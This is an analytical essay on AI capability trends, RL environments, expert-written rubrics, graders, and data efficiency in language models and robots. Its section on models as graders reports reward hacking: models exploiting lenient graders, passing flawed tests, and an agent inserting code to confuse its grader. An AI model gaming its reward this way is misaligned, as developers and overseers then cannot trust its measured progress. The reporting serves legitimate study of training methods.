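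However, the non-reasoning models also began improving faster. Their record rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11 points in the year to GPT-4.5. Without GPT-4.5, which had a huge training run, the rise is still 9 points. The straight line of 6 points a year does not show this change. Something other than long reasoning must have helped, such as better data or more compute, although some of these models may also have learned from the output of reasoning models.

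Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked at three more measures. Progress sped up on a combined mathematics index and on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It did not speed up on WeirdML V2, where a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. That test had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect. The measures on which progress sped up concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. Progress on work that is harder to check may have changed less.

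By 1 September 2026, the highest score on the index was 162.5, from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released in June. The trend line stood at about 165. Extended to mid-November, it reaches 168, with a 90% range of 164 to 174 for the next record. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index in November. Epoch AI changed its statistical method that month, so new scores may not be strictly comparable with the old ones. When Epoch AI tried the two models on its own work, neither met its standard for an employee, so a model can set a record on the index and still be some way from general AI.

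### What else changed at the same time

The timing can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because developers made several changes within a few months of each other. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* lists heavier use of reinforcement learning, more compute when models are run, and visible reasoning among those changes.

Spending grew throughout. Anthropic's spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI estimates that it grew fourfold per year, while OpenAI's grew threefold. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly triple the year before. We would expect reinforcement learning to make scores rise faster, but we would also expect a faster rise if developers had more compute and used it well.

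Using more compute to answer each question also raises scores. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models that do this. The Pro versions of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 each scored 2 to 3 points higher than the standard versions, equivalent to about two months of progress at the recent rate. These gains come from adding compute to models that already reason at length. Reasoning at all probably has a much larger effect, as the Qwen3 comparison suggests, but that comparison also includes differences in training.

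To separate these causes, researchers would need to start with copies of one base model, train some with reinforcement learning and others with the same amount of compute on more pre-training, and compare them all under the same output limit. The controlled studies of reinforcement learning have done parts of this at a far smaller scale, but nobody outside the companies can do it with a leading model.

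### Experiments, final runs and research staff

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. OpenAI spent another $1.8 billion on running its models for users. These figures come from investor documents that included projections for the last quarter, and the $5 billion total depends on Epoch AI's assumption that OpenAI spread some research costs over two years.

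Denain and Wu checked whether this was peculiar to OpenAI, using the stock-market filings of two Chinese companies:

| Company | Research and development compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's higher share comes largely from one family of video models, without which it would be about 12%. These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations performed, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

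The effects of methods and computing power on progress are hard to separate, because developing methods also takes computing power. DeepSeek's gain from V3 to R1 appears to have taken little if we count only the training of R1, but finding a method that works takes many failed runs. A lab can avoid some of those runs by copying methods that worked elsewhere.

Perhaps better researchers could make do with fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how well research labour can replace research compute, with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They used a standard formula from economics:

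research output = [*a* × *K*^ρ + (1 − *a*) × *L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

*K* is research compute, *L* is research labour and *a* sets their relative weight. How much extra labour raises output without extra compute depends on ρ. Suppose *a* is 0.5 and a company gets ten times as much research labour with the same compute. If ρ is 0.5, its output grows 4.3 times, and more labour keeps raising it. If ρ is −1, its output grows only 1.8 times, and no amount of labour can more than double the original output.

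Whitfill and Wu got opposite results from their two models. In the baseline model, labour and compute were substitutes, so more researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. The "frontier experiments" model accounts for realistic experiments needing more compute as leading models grow. Labour and compute were complements in that model, so a shortage of compute would hold back even a very large staff. Data on four companies are not enough to determine which model is right. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable inventions show their full benefit only at large scale. This favours the frontier experiments model, because researchers can miss such inventions in small tests.

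AI systems have begun to do some of the research themselves. According to Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, but added that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. Anthropic's compute was also growing fast, so the estimate doesn't show what extra labour can do on its own.

### Does the machine have to stand in one place?

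The original argument refers to very large machines, which suggests one enormous computer. In ordinary training, groups of chips process different parts of the data and combine their adjustments after every step, so they need very fast connections. But Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that they had to train GPT-4.5 across several clusters because the compute they needed "was not available as part of one cluster". Those clusters may still have been close together.

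Prime Intellect and its partners released the model INTELLECT-1 in November 2024. They trained it on machines on three continents, which worked separately for 100 steps at a time before combining their results. It has 10 billion parameters and learned from 1 trillion tokens, so training it took about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Training GPT-5 took about 1,100 times as much compute, and training Grok 4 took more than 8,000 times as much.

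INTELLECT-1 scored 100.2 on the capability index, while Meta's LLaMA-13B, a slightly larger model released 21 months earlier, scored 99.9. INTELLECT-1's low score is therefore probably due more to its size than to the distance between its machines, although a model released that much later should have benefited from better methods. It is still unknown whether training across distant sites works at a thousand times the scale, because larger models have more parameters to send between sites.

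Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites. GPUs that only generate attempts, like most of those in Khatri and colleagues' 80-GPU setup, don't have to combine adjustments with each other at every step. An attempt of 10,000 tokens takes up about 40 kilobytes at four bytes per token. The updated parameters sent back to these GPUs are much larger, about 20 gigabytes for a model the size of INTELLECT-1 at two bytes per parameter, but they can be sent less often. A developer that uses more of its compute to generate attempts therefore has less need to keep all its chips in one building.

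## Records of what developers buy from human experts

Reinforcement learning lets a model produce its own attempts, but someone has to supply the tasks and decide how to grade the attempts. Developers pay people to do much of this work, so their purchases show what kind of human supervision they still want and roughly how much they value it.

### From labels to rubrics

The workers who labelled ImageNet only had to recognise things like cats. Training a chatbot asked more of people. In 2022, OpenAI described how it made InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, with the help of about 40 contractors:

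1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A second model learned to predict these rankings, using about 33,000 prompts.
3. The first model answered about 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning made an answer more likely if the second model scored it highly. No person had to judge these answers.

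Ranking *K* answers gives *K*(*K* − 1)/2 comparisons, so ranking nine gives 36. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. For following instructions, a fairly small amount of human work helped more than making the model over 100 times larger.

Training of this kind made chatbots sound clever but left them unreliable, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on a Chinese news site about people who train AI systems. Programming was an exception because its results are easy to check. AI companies responded by paying professionals to write tests for other kinds of work. A worker whom the feature calls Katya joined several hundred people on a project for Mercor, a company that recruits experts and sells training data. They spent hours on each task, making up a question that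 a user might ask, writing an ideal answer, and listing in detail what made it ideal.

Such a list is called a rubric. A grader can use it to mark any number of attempts, including good ones that nobody anticipated, while an ideal answer gives the model a single good response. Katya's project also paid for the ideal answers, which are labels even in the narrow sense, so developers have not given up the older kind of supervision.

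At least one supplier is shifting quickly toward reinforcement learning. Chetan Rane, a head of product at the data company Scale AI, said in February 2026 that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). This is a seller's account of its own business, which had also changed for other reasons. Meta had absorbed most of Scale AI, after which several other developers largely stopped buying from it (Kourabi and Patel, 2026, *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis).

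### One environment from start to finish

An RL environment is a simulated setting in which a model practises, and a way to score its attempts. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, gives the example of a developer that wants its model to make better slides. The developer orders a working copy of PowerPoint from a data company, whose engineers build it. No program can check whether slides look good, so the data company might hire management consultants and professional designers to write a scoring rubric. The model then repeatedly makes slide decks in the copy, and training reinforces whatever scores well on the rubric.

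Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, describe a finished product in more detail. They work for Surge AI, which sells environments, and theirs simulates customer support at an imaginary shop for computer parts:

1. Engineers build the shop's software, with 23 tools for jobs such as searching orders and processing returns. Other workers fill it with more than 2,500 consistent records of customers, products, warranties and so on.
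2. Experts write the tasks and a rubric for each. One criterion might be that the answer must point out that a power supply is too weak for the customer's graphics card.
3. The model makes 16 attempts at each task. Each attempt runs in its own copy of the shop, so a refund in one copy has no effect on the others.
4. A second language model reads the final response and decides whether it meets each criterion.
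5. A program computes the reward:

reward = criteria met / criteria in the rubric

GRPO then compares the 16 rewards and adjusts the model. If an attempt meets six of a rubric's eight criteria, it earns 0.75. With nine possible scores, the reward can carry up to about 3.2 bits instead of one.

Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, on one pass through 1,000 tasks. The model then met every criterion on 36.8% of 150 tasks held out of training, up from 25.4%. Its score also rose from 18.8% to 25.6% on Toolathlon, an outside test whose jobs range from managing servers to marking coursework.

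So the model learned something in the environment that carried over to other software. The experiment doesn't show how much of this came from the experts, because Mehta and colleagues did not train a second copy on machine-made tasks or simpler rubrics. They left that comparison for future work.

### Prices and buyers

For a 2026 Epoch AI article, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people from AI developers and companies that sell environments, nine in calls and nine in writing. The article does not name them. The table gives the prices they reported, along with an outside estimate for simple websites.

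| Item | Price | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Simple copy of a website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel, outside analysts |
| Faithful copy of a complex program such as Slack | About $300,000 | One unnamed interviewee |
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Several unnamed interviewees |
| Sole use of a product | 4 to 5 times the shared price | Two unnamed sellers |

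At these prices, 1,000 tasks like those in the computer shop would cost between $200,000 and $2 million.

Why would anyone pay $2,000 for one exercise? Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, answer by working out how much compute a developer spends on each task. Their company, Mechanize, sells carefully made tasks, so it benefits if developers agree. They assume that a model will soon write 500,000 tokens per attempt and make 64 attempts, and they value the computing at the $15 per million tokens that xAI charged for Grok 4:

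500,000 × 64 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

If the developer uses the task in five training runs, the total is $2,400. Saving a few hundred dollars on the task makes little sense if a poor task would waste most of that total. The calculation depends on the assumed length of an attempt, and xAI's price measures what the computing could earn, which may be well above what it costs to provide. But the conclusion is consistent with the controlled experiments, in which a model trained on too few problems overfitted when it got more attempts at each.

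Large developers do not publish their total spending on environments. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information, a technology news outlet, that Anthropic "had discussed" spending over $1 billion on environments over the next year. A discussion is weaker evidence than a budget, and much weaker than a record of spending. According to figures relayed by ForkLog, a news site, OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments in 2025, rising to $8 billion by 2030. If the 2025 figure is right, OpenAI planned to spend about a ninth as much on this work as on compute for research and development.

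The companies that sell experts' work to developers have grown fast. In spring 2026, Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* cited a report that put Mercor's revenue at $1 billion a year. By the second quarter its annual rate had reached $2 billion, according to Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026), which relays an advocacy group's summary of a Forbes investigation.

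Chinese developers buy from the same companies. *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, an article in Forbes's Bosnian edition, cites unnamed industry sources who told Forbes that six Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data firms. ChinaTalk gives about the same total and adds that only part of it is for environments. Mercor earned roughly 2% of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese customers, which would be about $40 million over a year. AfterQuery, a smaller seller, earned at least $50 million a year from them, or half its revenue. Most of these figures come from the Forbes investigation, so their agreement does not independently confirm them.

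These sales might help explain how Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking nearly matched Grok 4 with far less training compute. Kourabi and Patel believe that environments bought from Surge AI improved the model a great deal. If so, expert work replaced some of the compute Moonshot would otherwise have needed. But they give no measurement of this, and distillation or tuning for benchmarks could have produced the same scores.

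### Tasks that a simulator can repeat

For some skills, nobody can build a good training environment at any price. Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast) that a task must be repeatable as well as checkable, meaning that thousands of copies of a model can try it in parallel, each from exactly the same starting point.

Patel's main example is computer use, meaning tasks such as ordering goods or booking an event through ordinary websites. Models had improved at this much more slowly than at programming, even though it is easy to check whether the right item was ordered. A developer can give 1,000 agents identical copies of the same code, but Amazon would detect and block 1,000 agents going through its checkout. The developer has to build a copy of the site first, which takes a lot of labour. Patel also mentions other possible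 causes. Pre-training data contains less good visual material than text, and video quickly fills the limited input that a model can handle.

A model can practise shopping repeatedly on a copied website, but there is no equivalent for a lawsuit. The court's decision is a clear result, but it may take years, and nobody can rerun the case with one argument changed to find out which argument won it. Running a business is similar, and the market also changes in the meantime. GRPO trains a model by comparing its attempts at the same task, so the model could learn nothing from a single attempt. Lawyers could write mock trials for a model to practise on, but the verdicts would be only as good as the simulated judge.

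Developers are betting that this won't matter, because a model that practises on enough simulated tasks will learn general skills in planning, recovering from mistakes and learning new things. Patel regards this as an open question. The improvement on Toolathlon after training in a simulated computer shop is weak evidence for the developers' view, since Toolathlon also consists of software tasks, which take about 20 turns each and are very different from building a company. Rane, whose company sells this kind of training, told Kantrowitz that models do generalise to some extent but that this has "fundamental limitations".

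### Environments built by models

The best reply to the claim that developers depend on experts is that models can now do much of the experts' work. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model*, made 1,000 environments with almost no human input beyond a list of 100 popular website names. A language model did the rest:

1. It described 1,000 applications, such as an online shop, and wrote ten tasks for each.
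2. It designed a database for each application and filled it with the records that the tasks require.
3. It wrote the tools with which an agent can read and change the database.
4. It wrote code that compares the database before and after an attempt.

If the code for an environment crashed, a program sent the error message back to the model so it could fix the code. The process cost about $57 per 100 samples. If a sample is one environment with its ten tasks, that comes to about 6 cents per task, thousands of times less than the prices in the Epoch AI interviews. Wang and colleagues report that agents trained only in these environments did well on three outside tests of tool use.

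The tasks were probably easier than the ones experts write. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 62.6% of them but only 26.4% of the computer-shop tasks that Surge AI kept for testing. The scoring differed, since an answer to a computer-shop task must meet every criterion to pass. Still, a developer that wants to improve a leading model needs tasks the model sometimes gets wrong, and cheap tasks of that kind may run out before expert-written ones do.

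Developers can collect programming tasks automatically from existing human work. Kourabi and Patel describe a project called SWE-rebench, which started from 450,000 proposed changes to code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. It kept 21,336, fewer than 5%, mainly those where at least one test failed before the change and passed after it. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train V3.2. Programmers wrote these tests for their own projects, so nobody had to make labels for training, but the tasks still consist of human work. They are evidence against the narrow claim about human supervision, but not against the broad one.

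Other systems need even less from people. In *PhantomEnvironments* (2026), fixed rules generate fictional worlds where agents learn to search for facts. An extra task costs nothing and always has an exact answer, though according to the paper, environments made by people contain richer language. *SPADE* (2026) trains one model to design environments while another learns in them, so the tasks can become harder as the learner improves.

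Models can write rubrics too, though Kourabi and Patel found in January 2026 that people still wrote most of them. A few months later, *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reported that a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 1,000 to 3,000 examples with model-written rubrics, outperformed competing models trained on 16,000 to 90,000 examples. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), which presents a dataset from Surge AI, also reports large gains from modest amounts of data, but with rubrics written by experts. The two projects trained on different tasks, so their results don't show which kind of rubric is better.

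### Models as graders

Even when experts write the rubric, a model usually applies it, because training produces far too many attempts for people to read. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. Given one successful and one failed attempt at the same task, a model scored the successful one higher 73% to 78% of the time, depending on the scoring method, whereas guessing would give 50%. Such scores can still help despite their errors. Using them as a reward reduced the experience needed for training by a factor of about 1.8 in a robotics simulation and about 1.1 in mathematics.

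A model can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes, as DeepSeek found with its learned rewards. Researchers call this reward hacking, and the people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently described resistance to it as the most important quality of an environment.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI measured how reward hacking develops during training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong model as the grader. Every 25 steps, three leading models from different companies judged the same answers with the same rubrics. The researchers then counted how often all three judges marked a criterion as unmet when the grader had newly started to credit it.

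| Grader during training | Subject | Agreement with the judges before training | New credits that all three judges rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

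By the end of training with the weak grader, most of the model's apparent improvement was therefore false credit. The grader's most common mistake was accepting answers that met only one of a criterion's two requirements. On a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak grader performed best after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the model trained with the strong grader kept improving.

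Using a better model as the grader solved much of this problem without any extra human work, but it could not make up for what the rubric left out. Language models that judged the answers using the rubrics preferred the trained model's, while those that were given no rubric preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers covered more points but were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The language models agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other.

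In a worse case, training can destroy an ability while the rewards keep rising. In small controlled runs in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the share of answers that a flawed grader accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports that, as a grader's errors increased, the damage grew 2.3 times as steeply when the grader was too lenient as when it was too strict. A strict grader withholds some deserved rewards but doesn't reward bad work.

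Grading code by running it also produces errors. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 solutions from a collection that developers had used to train a programming model. Of these, 19.4% passed their tests but behaved differently from the correct fix in a situation the task described. Language models then tried to write better tests, but 61.9% of those tests rejected the correct fix. A program can discard such tests by running them on the correct fix, if somebody has already written one.

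Some loopholes are easy to close once people notice them. Researchers training an agent for *Gaia2* (2026) saw it put increasingly complicated code into its messages, which confused the model that graded them. They stopped this by adding a check on the style of the messages. Finding the loophole took human attention but no expertise in the subject of the task.

### Why developers might pay experts they could do without

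A developer will buy expert work whenever it is worth more than it costs, and that can be true even when progress doesn't depend on it. Suppose a developer spends $2,400 on compute for each task, and a task written by an expert for $1,000 teaches a model as much as two machine-made tasks that cost almost nothing to make. The expert's task costs $3,400 in total and the two machine-made tasks cost $4,800, so the developer saves $1,400 by hiring the expert. Without any experts, it could still make the same progress by spending 41% more.

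The same developer would also hire the expert if no number of machine-made tasks could teach the skill, and in that case progress on the skill would stop without experts. Because the sales figures would look the same in either case, they show that experts are worth paying for, but not that progress depends on them.

Sales can rise even if experts aren't scarce. One founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't that hard, but that managing them and checking their work is difficult as their number grows. A researcher at a smaller AI developer said that part of the difficulty was making sure contractors weren't just using language models to do the job.

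## Comparisons with human learners, robots and self-driving cars

Developers buy thousands of expert-written tasks to teach a model work that a new employee picks up from a few colleagues. People are therefore the best evidence that it is possible to learn with much less human input than today's models need. The strength of this evidence depends on how large the difference is and whether the comparison is fair.

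### How many words a person takes in

Dwarkesh Patel assumes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day, that makes

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words

by the age of 18, which he rounds to 200 million. He puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and the difference at nearly a millionfold. A factor of a million takes 200 trillion tokens, so it fits only the upper part of his range. DeepSeek-V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, about 70,000 times what a person takes in by 18.

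Researchers who study language learning often use lower figures for people. *Effects of High-Order Co-occurrences on Word Semantic Similarities* (2008) cites a 1997 estimate by Landauer and Dumais. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) relies on Hart and Risley's 1995 figures for American children. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) relies on a 2017 estimate by Gilkerson and colleagues. Frank's *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) gives a range for young children. The table's third column extends each rate to 18 years.

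| Estimate | Rate | Words by age 18 | DeepSeek-V3's tokens per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer and Dumais | 3,500 a day | 23 million | 640,000 |
| Gilkerson and colleagues | 13,000 a day | 85 million | 170,000 |
| Hart and Risley | 10 to 33 million by age three | 60 to 200 million | 75,000 to 250,000 |
| Frank | 100,000 to 1 million a month | 22 to 216 million | 69,000 to 690,000 |
| Patel | 2,000 an hour | 210 million | 70,000 |

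Patel's total is near the top of the range, so most other choices would widen the gap. Extending a toddler's rate to age 18 is crude, because older children also read and go to school. A token is often only part of a word, which makes the last column slightly too high. More seriously, DeepSeek-V3 also learned several languages, programming and a good deal of law and medicine, which no 18-year-old has done. The ratio therefore doesn't measure how much more data a model needs for the same skill.

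### Evolution as earlier training

People aren't born blank, and one objection is that billions of years of evolution served as their pre-training. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold the result of that pre-training. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, while a leading model takes up terabytes. The genome is actually about 750 megabytes, since it has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, at 2 bits each. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, so the genome has only one bit for about every 17,000 connections and cannot specify the strength of each one individually.

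Evolution could still have supplied a lot. Patel thinks it found good settings and goals for learning, and these can be very compact. AlphaGo Zero's whole loss function, for example, fits on one line. If he is right, people's advantage lies in how they learn, and researchers could in principle find an equivalent method.

He also argues that evolution can't explain why models need so much data to learn each new skill after pre-training. An educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, whereas he says a model trained with GRPO makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each. This last comparison is weaker, because DeepSeek used only 16 attempts per problem for R1-Zero, and extra attempts take computing power rather than human data.

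Patel argues that larger models will not close the gap, calculating that even an infinitely large one would save only a factor of about ten.

### Sight, hearing and touch

People also learn from what they see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that this raises a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. If the total is 100 billion, DeepSeek-V3 had only about 150 times as much data as a person. But he doubts that the extra sensory data explains human intelligence, because blind people and deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else. He adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words.

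This shows that people can do without sight or without hearing, but not without all their senses, so much of what they know about objects and space may still come from sensory data. But sensory data doesn't by itself make a machine learn efficiently. V-JEPA 2 learned from over a million hours of video, about ten times as many hours as an 18-year-old has been awake.

### Learning within a conversation

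A trained model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, as GPT-3 did. By this measure, models are already efficient learners, and they gain that ability from training on trillions of tokens.

The first step may take less training text than that. This kind of learning requires parts of the network that find an earlier passage resembling the current one and copy what came next. Research cited in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) found that these parts appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. That is 12 to 25 times Patel's total for a person, far below the multiple of 70,000. But these parts are only one requirement, and a generally useful ability probably takes much more text. Learning from a prompt also leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the model starts the next conversation without what it learned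 unless other software has kept notes.

Children seem to become better learners much earlier. Frank analysed parents' reports of which words 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months could say. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow with the child's age *t*:

odds ∝ *t*^κ

If κ is 1, each month of listening counts as much as the one before. The fitted values of κ were between 10.6 and 13.3. A child with a 1% chance of saying a certain word at age one would have a 2% chance by age two if κ were 1, and a 94% chance if κ were 10.6.

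Frank also trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech from recordings of children and their carers. The models' κ was close to 1, so they didn't get better at learning words during training. Part of the children's acceleration may come from better control of speech, because the reports cover only words that children say. Their maturing brains may also contribute. Frank's evidence is a statistical fit, and he hasn't tested the cause directly.

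### BabyLM

A fairer comparison gives a model a child-sized amount of text and then tests a skill that children have. BabyLM, an annual competition that began in 2023, does this. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, set out the rules for the latest round:

- In the Strict track, a model may learn from at most 100 million words of text. In the Strict-Small track, the limit is 10 million.
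- A model may see at most ten times that many words in total, counting repeats.
- Entrants can use the official collection, which includes speech to children, children's stories and film subtitles, or choose their own text.
- There is no limit on computing power. The organisers think that entrants probably don't use more of it than a child's brain does.

The best-known test in the competition, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Only one sentence in each pair is grammatical, and the model passes if it gives that one the higher probability. Guessing scores 50%. Some of the table's scores come from a review, *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026). The rest are 2026 results from the public leaderboard, as reported in *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) and *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

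| Learner | Words of text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner | 100 million | 86% |
| Best Strict model by 6 May 2026 | 100 million | 80.75% |
| Ten leading Strict-Small models, 8 September 2026 | 10 million | 67% to 73% |
| Individual adults | | About 90% |

The scores for 2026 are lower partly because the 2024 round had no limit on repeats, and because the Strict-Small ranking averages nine measures, of which BLiMP is only one. GPT-BERT also took a third of its text from Cosmopedia, which was written by a language model trained on far more than 100 million words.

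The gap in data is modest for ordinary grammar. Bazin and colleagues cite research in which children reach adult-like grammar by about five, after hearing some 50 million words. GPT-BERT gained five points when its text grew from 10 million to 100 million words. If each further tenfold increase added another five points, the model would need about 630 million words to reach 90%, or 13 times what a five-year-old has heard. This estimate is rough because it rests on two data points, and the gains may well shrink, but it puts the gap much closer to tenfold than to 70,000-fold.

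Models do worse on constructions that children rarely hear. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is", which belongs to the main clause. Moving the first one gives "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Children between three and five very rarely make that kind of mistake. But the models in *How poor is the stimulus?*, trained on 8.5 million words of speech to children, preferred questions based on word order. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 models did barely better than chance at forming questions, and that increasing the training data from 10 million to 50 million words didn't help.

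The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children could not learn such rules from what they hear unless they were born with constraints specific to language. Bazin and colleagues think the BabyLM results neither prove nor refute his claim. They also found no consistent benefit from training models on speech to children instead of Wikipedia, which suggests to them that models and children learn in different ways.

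The models lag further behind people in common sense than in grammar. On a test about everyday physical actions, the ten leading Strict-Small models of September 2026 scored between 36% and 41%, while guessing would score 37.5%. In the 2025 round, models still did worse than people on a set of language-understanding tasks, even after further training on labelled examples of those tasks.

BabyLM also gives some evidence on what would help. In 2024, entrants who used more computing power tended to do better, mostly by training on the same text more times. After the organisers limited repeats in 2025, Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relation between compute and scores in the two text-only tracks. More supervision didn't help much either. In a separate track that year, larger models commented on or scored the small model's writing, but no entry in that track beat the models in the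 Strict track.

The most successful entries changed the design of the network or the training objective, but no 2025 entry in the Strict track beat the organisers' baseline, which used the 2024 winner's design. In 2026, Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil improved BLiMP scores with a network that handles relations between words separately from the words themselves (*Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*). Yang and colleagues used an automated research system, Qiushi Engine, to read papers, devise methods and run experiments. Its best model led the Strict-Small ranking in September with an average of 42.25, against 41.80 for the nearest competitor.

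### Teaching robots by demonstration

A language model can learn from text that people have already written, but there is no comparable stock of records of how to move a robot's arm. Developers have to make these records themselves. A common method is teleoperation, which the newsletter Construction Physics describes:

1. A person uses controls connected to a robot to make it do a job, such as folding a shirt.
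2. A computer records the state of the robot and the pictures from its cameras throughout.
3. A model receives the record of one moment and predicts the robot's next movements. Training brings the prediction closer to what the person did.

This is supervised learning even in the narrow sense, because a person produces each correct movement for training, so the original argument about labels still applies to much of robotics. Each hour of data takes up a robot and an operator for at least an hour. Operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, and only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

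In 2026, the largest open collection of robot task demonstrations, ABC-130K, contained 3,500 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. One person working full time could record that much in less than two years. Patel speaks of millions of hours when private collections are included, but robots still can't do complex, open-ended jobs. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm within hours, so the arms are capable of more than current models can do with them.

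Companies are looking for cheaper data. Some have workers wear gloves or exoskeletons that record their movements and make them move more like a robot. In May 2026, the startup Shift offered to clean New York apartments for free so that it could film the work with cameras in the cleaners' caps and sell the recordings to robotics companies.

Whether money is a serious obstacle depends on how many usable hours a general-purpose robot would need, which nobody knows. At an assumed $50 per usable hour, a million hours would cost $50 million, a tenth of what OpenAI spent on final training runs in 2024. A billion hours would cost $50 billion.

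### What simulation can and can't replace

Robots can also practise in a simulator, which replaces human demonstrations with computing power. This has worked very well for walking. In March 2025, the company Figure described how a virtual copy of its humanoid robot tried to walk millions of times while a program scored each attempt. The simulator produced years of practice in a few hours, and the trained model could then make a real robot walk. Another company, Skild, trained a model for the equivalent of 1,000 years, and the model could control a four-legged robot even after engineers had sawn the robot's legs in half. Nearly every company that makes humanoid robots now teaches them to walk this way.

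Handling objects is harder, partly because a robot that moves at random almost never succeeds. Understanding AI describes a 2017 experiment in which researchers tried to teach a simulated robot to hammer in a nail. When they rewarded it only for success, it learned nothing. When they also rewarded steps such as picking up the hammer, it learned in 50 hours, but its technique was awkward. When they added 25 human demonstrations, it learned in about six hours and used the hammer better. The demonstrations thus replaced most of the computing, as we would expect when success by chance is very rare.

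The simulator can also be wrong. Simulators model the movement of a body over the ground quite accurately, but they are much worse at friction, soft materials and liquids. Researchers try to compensate by randomly varying friction and other properties during training, so that the real world resembles one more variation. OpenAI trained a robotic hand to solve a Rubik's Cube this way, with the equivalent of 13,000 years of practice.

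The Allen Institute for AI generated 5,704 hours of simulated practice in 94,200 different settings. A real robot then completed several tasks with rigid objects, such as putting an apple on a plate. The researchers did not test it on cloth, rope or food, or on tasks such as fitting a peg into a hole. Skild's chief executive, Deepak Pathak, expects that simulations with enough variety will solve these problems too, and in August 2026 the company released a model that was good at learning new tasks from people. Most of the experts who spoke to Understanding AI were less hopeful about simulation.

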